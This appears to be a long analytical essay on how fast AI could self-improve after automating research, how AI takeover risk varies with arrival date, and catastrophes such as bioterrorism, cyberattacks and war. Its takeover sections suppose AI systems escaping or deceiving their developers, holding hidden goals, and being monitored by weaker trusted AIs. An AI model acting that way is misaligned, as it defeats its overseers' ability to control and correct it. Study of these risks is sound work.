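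The data behind these estimates are poor. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in a field. Tadepalli's main figure for efficiency comes from the falling prices of models that anyone can download, whereas the figure for staff comes from companies that keep their best models closed. Headcounts also leave out the work that AI already does. If AI has been adding to research effort, effort has grown faster than the number of staff, and the true r is lower than estimated.

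Other errors could make the estimates too low. Most estimates cover only the initial training of a model and ignore later improvements, such as further training and better tools. They also measure how much cheaper AI has become to run or train, which may not capture the value of more intelligent researchers.

Tadepalli's model addresses part of this last problem. In a standard model, enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so the model separates efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. A self-sustaining acceleration needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people delay everything else. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

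The central estimate for the returns on capability is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Both conditions for an intelligence explosion hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the simulations only sample from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The simulations are more useful for showing what to measure. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

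These estimates already account for ideas getting harder to find, which is often raised as an objection to fast takeoff. AI researchers can remove duplicate text from their training data only once, for example, and later gains take more work. Anyone who accepts an r of 1.2 and then lowers it because ideas get harder to find is counting the same effect twice. However, r has to fall below 1 at some point, since physics limits how efficient software can be.

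Nobody knows how far away that limit on efficiency is. According to Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), one estimate is that an ideally efficient learner would be a brain the size of a honeybee's that learns for a million years. James Tillman, a researcher at Forethought, doubts this estimate because it extrapolates from a formula for balancing a language model's size against its training data.

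### Davidson's models and the AI Futures Model

In Davidson and Houlden's model of the loop, AI takes over research gradually rather than all at once, doing a larger share of the work as it becomes more efficient. In a 2026 model they built with Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek, AI also improves hardware. The four found that sufficiently fast automation of software and hardware research could cause explosive growth even if some tasks remained hard to automate. But nobody has good data on which tasks those will be or how much they will slow research down.

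In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues also used a much simpler model by Davidson, which gives superintelligence within about a year if software progress can sustain its own acceleration. Whether it can is disputed, so the result is an estimate of how long a fast takeoff would last, not evidence that one will happen.

The AI Futures Model covers the whole path from automated coding to superintelligence. After AI has automated coding, its research taste improves, so each AI researcher makes better use of the available computing power. Takeoff can therefore be fast in this model even if the number of AI researchers matters little.

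The group's November forecasts put a SAR in 2027 and possibly Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028, which implies a good chance that the step between them takes less than a year.

Patel's new date of 2030 for superintelligence rests on a similar view. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that earlier that year he would have put it at least most of a decade away. He now expects automated research to compress so much progress into one year that AI could match the best experts in every field as early as 2027.

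### Experiments need computing power

Researchers have to test most ideas about AI, and tests use chips. If the stock of chips is fixed, millions of automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results. Whether this would stop research from accelerating depends on how well more thinking can make up for fewer experiments.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, 2025) uses data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Its main model suggests that labour can replace computing power quite easily, so a shortage of chips need not prevent an intelligence explosion. The result reverses if useful experiments must be nearly as large as the biggest training runs.

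More efficient software wouldn't solve the problem in that case. Suppose a useful experiment needs 1% of the computing power of a full-sized training run. More efficient software lets the experiment run on less computing power, but it also lets the company train a more powerful model with the same chips, and an experiment relevant to that model still needs 1% of the computing power of a full-sized run. The company can never run more than a hundred such experiments in the time of one full-sized run, however many researchers it has.

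Some of the most important advances did depend on scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains with a lot of computing power but fairly small ones with little. The same is true of "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of a model for each token. AI researchers with small experiment budgets might overlook the next such idea. This dependence on scale also casts doubt on the estimates of r, since some of the past progress credited to better software may have been possible only because companies kept buying more chips.

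On the other hand, researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, and AI might learn to do this better. It could also look for improvements that need few or no experiments. The evidence doesn't settle the matter, but computing power is the most serious obstacle, because a strict limit on experiments could hold back progress even if r were otherwise high.

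Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues say the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. AI can create its own training data for coding, mathematics and much of AI research, where it can quickly check whether something worked, but in biology it may have to wait for laboratory results. So AI could far surpass people at AI research well before it surpassed them at everything, which would lengthen the step from SAR to superintelligence. Davidson, though, doubts that a data shortage would stop an intelligence explosion.

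### Steps that cannot run in parallel

Doubling the number of researchers helps only if they can do different useful things at the same time. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a factory that makes robots. However many engineers join the team, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Standard models leave out this limit, so they allow progress to be arbitrarily fast if there are enough researchers.

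Better tools can raise the limit. A simulator of the factory would let engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents does something similar for AI research. Trammell therefore adds a variable to the model for the technology of dividing up and recombining research. If this technology improves at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual results hold. If it lags somewhat behind, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation speeds up progress but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely.

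Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than human ones, because they can start with the same knowledge and share all their notes. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, and his argument is mainly about its timing.

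The time it takes to go once around the loop, from one AI system to an improved successor, also limits how fast AI can progress. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, focuses on this limit. Training runs can currently take three months or more. If every improvement needed a new run of that length, a doubling in 16 hours, like the last one in the table for r = 1.9, would be impossible. Ord proves that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the length of the loop shrinks towards zero, which he considers highly unlikely.

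A minimum length for each loop of AI improvement rules out the infinities in the equations, but it doesn't rule out a takeoff of a year or less. Suppose that each loop takes three months, that the first doubles efficiency, and that each later loop brings twice as many doublings as the last. After a year there have been 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 doublings, a gain of more than 30,000-fold. Companies can also shorten the loop by improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch.

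### Alexander's estimates of the gaps

In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045, and separately estimates how long after AGI three other developments would happen.

| Event after AGI | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
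| AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | Under 1 year | Under 4 years | Under 10 years |
| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | Under 3 years | Under 10 years | Not given |
| AI with its own laboratories and factories could advance technology by a century in one year | Under 2 years | Under 10 years | Under 50 years |

On these figures, AI would probably surpass the top geniuses before ordinary firms had finished adopting AI that matched their staff. Alexander based his estimate for diffusion on the personal computer, which took about 20 years to spread after it became invaluable for most jobs. He halved that to about 10 years because AI has so far spread faster. He thinks it might take longer, mainly because of regulation, or less time, mainly because AI could install itself and train a firm's employees.

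His estimate for surpassing geniuses rests partly on chess and Go, where AI went from first beating professionals to beating everyone in only a few years. But those games have clear rules and unlimited practice matches, so progress in fields without them could be slower. The four-year median also starts from a milestone other than SAR and ends when AI beats the top geniuses in most fields, so it doesn't measure the time from SAR to superintelligence. AI could reach that endpoint before it is much better than the best people at virtually everything. Alexander called the speed of self-improvement one of the biggest blanks in his thinking, and didn't think anyone else knew it either.

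### Telling a fast takeoff from a slow one

The arrival date depends on how soon AI can do all of AI research, and the speed of the takeoff depends on what happens after that, so a late arrival can be followed by a fast or a slow takeoff. In Dean's story, for example, both branches start in January 2033. If AI research becomes fully automated at the start of 2034 and the first doubling takes six months, the tenth doubling ends in late 2036 if r = 1.2, but not until 2049 if r = 0.7.

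As Kokotajlo argued, a sudden jump in the pace of progress is more likely if AI research is automated in the 2030s rather than sooner, because companies will have more chips by then. But if AI does a large share of research for years without speeding it up much, r is probably low or some bottleneck is strong, and both are reasons to expect a slow takeoff.

The clearest sign that progress can sustain its own acceleration would be software efficiency doubling faster each time while computing power and human staff stay fixed. A company could measure this by tracking how much computing power its AI needs to reach the same score on a set of tasks. If the first three doublings took 6, 5.2 and 4.5 months, progress would be sustaining its own acceleration, with r = 1.2. If they took 6, 7.4 and 9.1 months, it would be slowing, with r = 0.7. METR found that progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast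 as before, but the company was also adding chips and staff, so the finding doesn't show whether progress would keep accelerating without them.

If takeoff is very fast, this evidence will come late. At r = 1.9, the first three doublings take 11 months, and the other seven take two more months. It would therefore be safer to estimate r and the strength of the bottlenecks before AI does all the research. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. This would show when extra agents start to duplicate one another's work. Companies could run a similar test with different amounts of computing power for experiments.

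Outsiders can't do most of this work because the companies hold the data. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. In a note published by METR (2026), Whitfill and Tom Cunningham say the most uncertain part of the loop is how more capable models affect the pace of algorithmic progress. They examined many possible bottlenecks but found overwhelming evidence for none of them, so they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

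## How the risk of AI takeover varies with the arrival date

Most people who have estimated the risk of an AI takeover for several arrival dates think the risk is lower if advanced AI arrives later, but they disagree widely about how high it is for any given date. Whether a delay would make people safer is a separate question that depends a lot on what causes the delay.

### Estimates by arrival date

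The most direct evidence is four years old. *Forecasting thread* (Lifland, 2022) asked readers of two online forums how likely an AI-caused existential catastrophe would be if AGI arrived in each of five periods. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could achieve. This includes most takeovers and some other disasters. Each question received 40 to 43 answers.

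| AGI arrives | Median answer | Greenblatt | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Lifland's chance of arrival in this period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 87% | 73% | 95% | 65% | 1% |
| 2025–2030 | 75% | 53% | 90% | 60% | 8% |
| 2030–2040 | 65% | 41% | 75% | 55% | 28% |
| 2040–2060 | 46% | 30% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| After 2060 | 34% | 28% | 50% | 45% | 38% |

Almost everyone gave lower risk estimates for later dates, but two participants thought AGI after 2060 would be much more dangerous than AGI before 2030. Estimates for any single period varied more than the medians did between periods, ranging from 3% to 96% for AGI in the 2030s. The participants were volunteers from communities that already worried about AI, and the thread gave them no definition of AGI. Kokotajlo accidentally voted twice, but removing apparent duplicates changes no median by more than about three points.

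Lifland gave humanity about a 50% chance of avoiding catastrophe, divided among three scenarios that depend differently on the arrival date. He assigned 10 percentage points to alignment turning out to be easy, in which case the date would hardly matter. Another 20 points went to researchers solving alignment mainly through hard technical work, probably with help from weaker AIs. Extra years would help most here because the field could grow, though they might not bring more time with powerful systems to study. The remaining 20 points went to technical work combined with coordination to slow development. He was unsure whether a later arrival would help in this scenario, because there might be more warning incidents, but the leading developers might by then have no interest in alignment.

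More recently, in February 2026, the organisers of an invitation-only summit on existential risk surveyed attendees, who lead work on the problem. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Half of the answers fell between 14% and 50%. The median date for AGI, defined in the survey as the ability to automate over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, was 2033.

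Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in dates statistically account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. The weak correlation doesn't show that the date is unimportant, because the survey compared people with different expectations, whereas Lifland asked each person in the thread to imagine different dates. One commenter objected that the organisers had chosen attendees partly for certain shared views, and guessed that the group represented about 30% of thinking on the subject.

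Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, held a two-day workshop in 2023 with about 20 forecasters and specialists. The median forecast was a 2% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2030. That figure combines the chance of very capable AI arriving by then with the danger if it does. To illustrate, if participants thought early arrival had a 10% chance and all the risk came from it, the risk given early arrival would be 20%. Only five or six people answered each question on average, and the organisers treated the results as tentative.

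In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a similar catastrophe, in which AI leads to the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The questions assumed different speeds of AI progress up to 2030, and the table gives the median expert's answers.

| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
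| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress usually means early arrival, so these answers also suggest that risk falls with later dates. But they are estimates about deaths, so they leave out a takeover that kills no one and include an engineered pandemic. This difference in definition can explain only part of the gap between the panel's 10% and the 75% in Lifland's thread. Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover would kill about half of living people in expectation, so counting deaths might roughly halve an estimate, but 75% is more than seven times 10%.

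Most of the gap is probably a disagreement about how dangerous advanced AI is, and news about dates will not settle that quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, sceptical and concerned forecasters each spent 25 to 100 hours on the subject. The typical pair differed by 22.7 percentage points on the chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100. Learning the answer to one of the most informative questions due to resolve by 2030 would be expected to narrow that difference by only about 1.2 points.

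### Why the risk might fall

A later arrival gives the field of AI safety more time to grow. According to Forethought, the effective altruism community, which supports much of this work, has grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years of such growth would multiply its resources by between two and six. Attendees at the February summit broadly agreed that the field lacks skilled people more than money. Training researchers takes years, so extra time is especially valuable.

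If spending on more capable AI rises faster than spending on safety, the safety field could be larger in 2035 and still be further behind. Safety researchers can also test their methods only on AI that exists, so a year with nearly human-level AI may teach them more than several years before it. A late arrival doesn't guarantee an extra year with such AI.

Later arrival also leaves more time for a warning incident. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050 and, if it happens, a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying these gives about a 16% chance by 2031 and 31% by 2035. AI that arrived in either 2028 or 2035 would therefore probably come without such a warning.

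A warning also helps only if people act on it. Participants in the Metaculus workshop gave a 30% chance that the United States would limit the computing power allowed in training runs by 2025 if AI caused a moderate catastrophe first, compared with 10% if it didn't. (A catastrophe counted as moderate if it led a senior official of a major power to express concern publicly.) If the chance of an incident rises from 16% to 31%, as in the panel's estimates, the chance of restrictions rises only from about 13% to 16%. This calculation is rough because the two groups defined the incidents differently.

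Governments might also draw the wrong lesson from a major incident. The panel most often expected one to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Such an event might lead governments to demand more reliable software without prompting anyone to check AI systems for hidden goals. But governments sometimes act without a disaster. In June 2026, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

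Institutions should improve with time for other reasons too. Officials would have years of experience with weaker AI, and useful ideas from fields such as cybersecurity would have time to develop. The median expert on the panel gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 75% chance by 2034. A government that had done this once would be better prepared to do it again. However, a ban on release doesn't stop a company from using the model internally, and the takeover in *AI 2027* begins during internal use.

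Forethought gives another reason, the speed of takeoff. Many plans for preventing takeover use weaker, trusted AIs to monitor stronger ones, help train them, and protect important computer systems. These plans work best if each generation is only slightly more capable than the last. A later arrival helps these plans only if takeoff is also slower.

### Why the risk might not fall

The later AI arrives, the more computing power will be available to it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in 2023 that the safest combination was early arrival and slow takeoff, partly because early arrival would leave a smaller surplus of chips. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year, it would be 128 times as large in 2035 as in 2028. An AI that escaped or deceived its developers could then run far more copies of itself, and it would have more machines to control. In Dean's story, the United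 States and China have 240 million robots by 2032.

How a later arrival affects the risk of takeover depends on why AI is late. If human-level AI needs enormous computing power, the chips of 2035 may be only just enough to run it. But if it needs a new idea, companies could find that idea when they already have more chips than they need, which could cause the sudden jump that Kokotajlo described. Robots add to the risk in either case, though an AI could also gain power without them.

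A longer wait might also allow more developers to catch up, which would raise the risk if one careless developer is enough to cause a takeover. If each developer independently had a 5% chance of losing control of its AI, the chance that at least one would do so is 19% with four developers and 40% with ten. Participants in the Metaculus workshop expected about four developers to be near the front when transformative AI arrived, with the middle half of estimates ranging from two to seven. But they also gave at least even odds of more than ten leading developers in 2030, which is inconsistent with that forecast.

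More developers don't necessarily mean more risk, because one company's AI could help stop another's. Training costs may also keep the number of developers small. It seems more certain that safety researchers would lose influence. Many now work at or advise the leading companies, and Forethought expects them to have less access if governments or newer companies take the lead.

According to Forethought, the most convincing reason to think early arrival might be safer is that the way AI is trained may later change. Today's models first learn from human writing, which gives them a detailed understanding of what people value that later training can build on. An AI that learned from scratch by winning games such as *StarCraft* would have no such understanding. Superintelligence is more likely to come from the current method if it arrives early.

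However, an AI can understand human values without sharing them, and the advantage could shrink before any new paradigm appears. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Kokotajlo notes that companies began greatly expanding reinforcement learning in 2024 and that it could come to make up most of training. Models would then spend more of their training learning to succeed at tasks and less learning to imitate people. So the paradigm argument still favors early arrival, but probably less than it would have in 2022.

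The last worry is geopolitical. *Are short timelines actually bad?*, a 2023 essay, argues that China might have a bigger role if language models had taken off ten years later, and that coordinating between countries is much harder than coordinating within one. Participants in the Metaculus workshop gave only a 16% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty by 2030 requiring both to be open about their large training runs.

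The risk of a close race between the United States and China is a stronger argument against very late arrival than against arrival in the 2030s. Will MacAskill, who wrote Forethought's analysis with Mia Taylor, gives the United States a 95% chance of beating China to AGI on short timelines, 80% on medium timelines and 50% on long ones. A race is most likely to be close when the odds are even, and a close race leaves the least time for caution.

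Forethought concludes that the overall risk is quite likely lower on longer timelines. That seems right for a moderate delay to the mid-2030s, if nothing unusual causes it. A larger safety field and more experienced governments would help in many situations, while a large surplus of chips or a new paradigm may never appear. The size of the reduction is much less certain.

### How the dates change the overall estimate

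A person's overall estimate of the risk of AI takeover is an average of their estimates for each arrival date, weighted by how likely they think each date is. For example, someone might think the risk is 40% if AI arrives early, 25% if it arrives at a medium date, and 15% if it arrives late. These figures and the weights in the table are invented.

| Arrival | Risk of takeover | Weight if medium dates are likeliest | Weight if early dates are likeliest |
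|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| Medium | 25% | 50% | 30% |
| Late | 15% | 30% | 10% |
| **Overall risk** | | **25%** | **33%** |

The overall risk is 0.2 × 40% + 0.5 × 25% + 0.3 × 15% = 25% with the first set of weights and 33% with the second. The person's estimate of the overall risk has risen by eight percentage points, even though they haven't changed their mind about how dangerous AI would be at any given date.

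A change in the expected arrival date therefore matters more when the risk falls steeply with later arrival. Lifland's 2022 estimates fell fairly little with later dates. If he had kept them but given a 60% chance to arrival in 2025–2030, 30% to the 2030s and 10% to 2040–2060, his overall risk would have risen from about 50% to 57.5%. The thread's median answers fall more steeply, and the same change in weights would raise the overall risk from about 49% to 69%.

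In 2026, many forecasters moved their predicted arrival dates earlier. Those who believe the risk is lower if AI arrives later should therefore have become more worried, unless they also learned something reassuring about alignment. A sceptic who thinks the risk is 2% whatever the arrival date has no reason to change that estimate.

### The effect of delay

The table above gives the risk associated with each arrival date. Delaying AI from an early date to a medium one would not necessarily cut the risk from 40% to 25%. Early arrival may mean that AI is easy to improve, which would also make the takeoff fast. In that case, people who delayed AI by a few years would still face a fast takeoff.

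Suppose the risk of AI takeover depends only on the speed of takeoff, and is 50% if takeoff is fast and 10% if it is slow. The risk would still be higher if AI arrived early, because early arrival is more common in worlds where takeoff is fast.

| Arrival | Chance that takeoff is fast | Resulting risk of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 75% | 40% |
| Medium | 37.5% | 25% |
| Late | 12.5% | 15% |

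These risks are the same as in the earlier example, but here a delay would achieve nothing. The same three figures could also arise if delay gave researchers time to solve alignment, in which case it would help. Estimates of risk by date can't distinguish between these two explanations.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* explains that early arrival goes with fast takeoff in the AI Futures Project's model partly because the team linked its assumptions about how quickly coding skill and research taste improve. The simulations therefore aren't independent evidence of this connection.

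The reason for a late arrival also matters. In a comment on the 2022 thread, Kokotajlo explained why his figure for 2040–2060 was higher than he had expected. If he came to believe, as Cotra did, that AI was hard to build, his overall estimate would fall below 50%. But he thought AI was fairly easy to build, so if it hadn't arrived by 2042, something strange might have delayed it. He imagined a frightening accident in 2025, followed by a successful ban that lasted 15 years until North Korea built AI anyway. AI would then be cheaper to make, and takeoff would be faster because unused computing power had built up.

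Arrival in 2042 could be fairly safe if progress had been difficult and gradual, but dangerous if a ban had just collapsed. The AI Futures Project's forecasts from mid-2026 assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. Their late dates therefore represent worlds where AI is hard to build, and a government can't use the risk in those worlds to estimate what it would gain by slowing AI that is easy to build.

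The value of delay also depends on when the extra time comes. Suppose companies speed up progress today and researchers lose a year of preparation. The speed-up also uses up some easy improvements, so progress near the dangerous level is slower and researchers get six months back at that stage. If a month at that stage is worth two months now, there is no net loss of useful preparation, but if it is worth only one, the world loses six months. Nobody has measured how much time researchers would get back or how much a month at that stage is worth, and companies have limited control over takeoff speed.

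This reasoning also supports slowing AI development once AI is nearly able to automate research. A delay at that point would give people time to study the systems that matter, provided it applied to those who would otherwise race ahead. An estimate of the takeover risk under a deliberate pause therefore has to specify who stops, when, and what they do with the time.

### What the future is worth without a takeover

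The benefit of preventing a takeover also depends on how good the future would be without one. Humanity might avoid takeover and still end up under a permanent dictatorship, for example. Forethought estimated that a future without takeover is worth 30–50% more if AI research is fully automated in 2035 rather than 2027.

MacAskill and Taylor assumed that nearly all the value lies in reaching a future close to the best possible one. They each estimated the chance of avoiding four kinds of failure and multiplied the probabilities. Each probability is conditional on humanity having avoided takeover and the failures in the rows above it.

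| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control by fewer than 20 people | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding later failures of reflection or compromise | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
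| All four | 21% | 27% | 16% | 4.4% | 6.8% | 4.2% |

In the last kind of failure, people might lock in their values too early, or groups with different values might fail to reach a fair compromise. The total for 2035 is about 1.3 times the total for 2027 for Taylor, and about 1.5 times for MacAskill. Forethought estimates that the medium case is also 55–90% better than the long one, but the upper end uses a total of 14% for Taylor's long case, when the four figures actually multiply to about 16%. With the corrected total, Taylor's medium case is about 75% better than the long case instead of 93%.

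The first row shows why the middle date can have the lowest risk. In the short case, Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over every other country, and China a 10% chance. Taylor estimates that an American advantage would lead to extreme concentration of power 22% of the time, and a Chinese one about 50% of the time. The total risk is therefore 0.85 × 22% + 0.10 × 50%, or about 24%. If AI arrives in 2035, the 22% falls to 10%, because a slower takeoff and better preparation make a coup harder, but China's chance of gaining the advantage triples to 30%. The total is then about 20%. If AI arrives in 2045, China's chance reaches 50%, which cancels the improvement.

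Forethought says the short case is worse mainly because of the risk of extreme power concentration. In the table, however, the last two kinds of failure account for most of the difference, although slightly less extreme concentration of power also affects the third row. If only the first two rows counted, the future would be worth 4–6% more in the medium case than in the short one. The rest of the difference comes from judgements about people's values and how well they would reflect on them, which are especially hard to support with evidence.

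Someone who thinks an ordinary free and prosperous future is nearly as good as the best one would therefore find a much smaller difference. MacAskill and Taylor had first expected longer timelines to look better, and they wrote that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have favoured the short case. They thought the result mattered less than getting people to include the value of the future in such comparisons.

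### Where effort does most good

To compare efforts to prevent takeover, Forethought multiplies the reduction in risk that someone could achieve by the value of a future without takeover. If such a future is worth 30–50% more in the medium case, a person should concentrate on the short case only if they could reduce the risk by at least 30–50% more in that case. The decision also depends on how likely each case is, which this comparison leaves out.

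Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may achieve more if timelines are short, because few others will have had time to react. Money is harder to use quickly. Forethought doubts that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars before 2028, because new organisations need time to hire and train people. With more time, funders could support larger projects and, if takeoff is slow, might be able to pay for huge numbers of AIs to do safety research.

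In an invented example of the comparison, the short case has a probability of 60%, the medium case has a probability of 30%, and the future is worth 1.4 times as much in the medium case as in the short one.

| | Reduction in risk, short case | Reduction in risk, medium case | Expected benefit, short case | Expected benefit, medium case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 1.5 points | 1 point | 0.6 × 1.5 × 1 = 0.90 | 0.3 × 1 × 1.4 = 0.42 |
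| Funder | 0.5 points | 1 point | 0.6 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.30 | 0.3 × 1 × 1.4 = 0.42 |

The researcher should concentrate on the short case, but the funder should prefer the medium case even though it is only half as likely. The two kinds of work overlap, since research aimed at early arrival can train people and produce methods that remain useful if AI arrives later.

Other work tries to improve the future if humanity avoids AI takeover, for example by preventing coups. Its benefits count only if there is no takeover, so Forethought tentatively recommends that people doing this work focus on longer timelines, when takeover is less likely. With the invented takeover risks of 40% for early arrival and 15% for late arrival, the chance of avoiding takeover rises from 60% to 85%, so the same improvement would be worth about 1.4 times as much in the late case.

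That advantage is small compared with the recent changes in forecasts. If early arrival has a probability of 60% and late arrival 10%, work on coups would have to achieve more than four times as much in the late case to be worth postponing. Attendees at the February summit, whose median date for AGI was 2033, already wanted more work on preventing people from seizing power with AI. Their average answer was +0.78 on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), compared with −0.14 for work on misaligned AI. But those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI as well.

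## Catastrophes that do not require an AI takeover

AI could help cause a catastrophe even if it always did what its users asked. Terrorists could use it to make weapons, major states could fight over who leads in AI, and a few people could use it to take over a country. People could also hand so many jobs and decisions to AI that they lost their influence without anyone seizing it. If superintelligence arrives later, researchers have more time to prevent an AI takeover, but everyone faces these other dangers in the meantime.

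### Risks that accumulate and risks that come once

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk exists for as long as some condition lasts, so the total risk grows with time. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. People face a step risk once, during a transition, and its size doesn't generally depend on how long the transition takes. The standard example is the creation of the first superintelligence.

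Suppose, for illustration, that powerful AI brings a 0.5% chance of catastrophe every year. The chance of at least one catastrophe over n years is then 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which is about 1% over two years and 5% over ten. Over a long period, the risk depends heavily on whether defences improve faster than threats.

| Yearly risk | Total after two years | Total after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.5% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
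| Starts at 0.5% and falls by a fifth each year | 0.9% | 2.2% |
| Starts at 0.5% and rises by a fifth each year | 1.1% | 12.3% |

Bostrom thought the state risks of the world before advanced AI were low compared with the step risk from AI itself, according to *Superintelligence 27*, an online discussion of his book. This is clearly right for natural disasters. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk* (McAleese, 2022) cites an estimate that they have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing an existential catastrophe.

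Medium scenarios include a long period when AI can help attackers, armies and rulers but can't yet protect everyone else from them. This period lasts about two years in *AI 2027* and most of a decade in Dean's story. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes the same contrast, in which people might face either a long period of possible catastrophes or a sudden threat to their existence, depending on how AI develops.

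### Biological and cyber attacks

AI can help an attacker by explaining laboratory methods that usually take years to learn and by working out why an experiment failed. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimated a baseline risk of 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving.

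Most participants didn't expect AI to outperform people on that test until after 2030, but it already had, according to a TIME article carried by Wish Pittsburgh. The higher estimate is therefore probably closer to what the experts would say about today's AI, although it also assumed other abilities. At 1.5% a year, the chance of at least one such epidemic is about 3% over two years and 14% over ten.

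*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar result with a simple model of attacks by one person. The model assumes that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. Under these assumptions, the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. Expected deaths rise by 12,000 a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

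An epidemic of that size would have to be several hundred times as deadly to kill a tenth of humanity. Neither estimate shows how likely that is. AI that could help design new viruses would make it more likely, so the worst attacks may become possible only later in a medium timeline. The estimates are also uncertain because nobody has observed enough such attacks to check them, and forecasts of very rare events can change enormously with the wording of the question.

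Several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons (*International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). But safeguards on the best models gain only limited time if models that anyone can download are months behind. Attackers might have a downloadable model that could help them build such weapons for eight years before superintelligence arrives in a medium timeline, compared with one year in a short timeline.

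Those years also give defenders time to build resilience, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and to speed up vaccine development and improve air filters in public buildings. These defenses work only if governments pay for them, and an attacker needs to find only one gap.

Defenders have better prospects against cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that criminals and groups linked to governments use AI in real attacks. But software maintainers can use the same AI to find flaws, and a flaw stays fixed once they have patched it and everyone has installed the update. Hospitals and power companies often run old software, so the most dangerous time is probably soon after AI becomes much better at hacking. A sudden jump in ability would give them less warning than gradual improvement.

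A longer wait therefore probably raises the chance of at least one serious biological attack, while the yearly risk from cyberattacks could well fall. It's much less clear whether waiting raises the chance that an attack kills a large share of humanity, because that depends on whether defences are ready before AI can help design much deadlier viruses.

### War over a lead in AI

The prospect of a decisive military advantage can make an AI race seem worth winning, but it also gives a country that is behind a reason to start a war. If its leaders expect a rival's AI to give the rival that advantage, they might attack while they still can, because waiting could leave them permanently unable to defend themselves.

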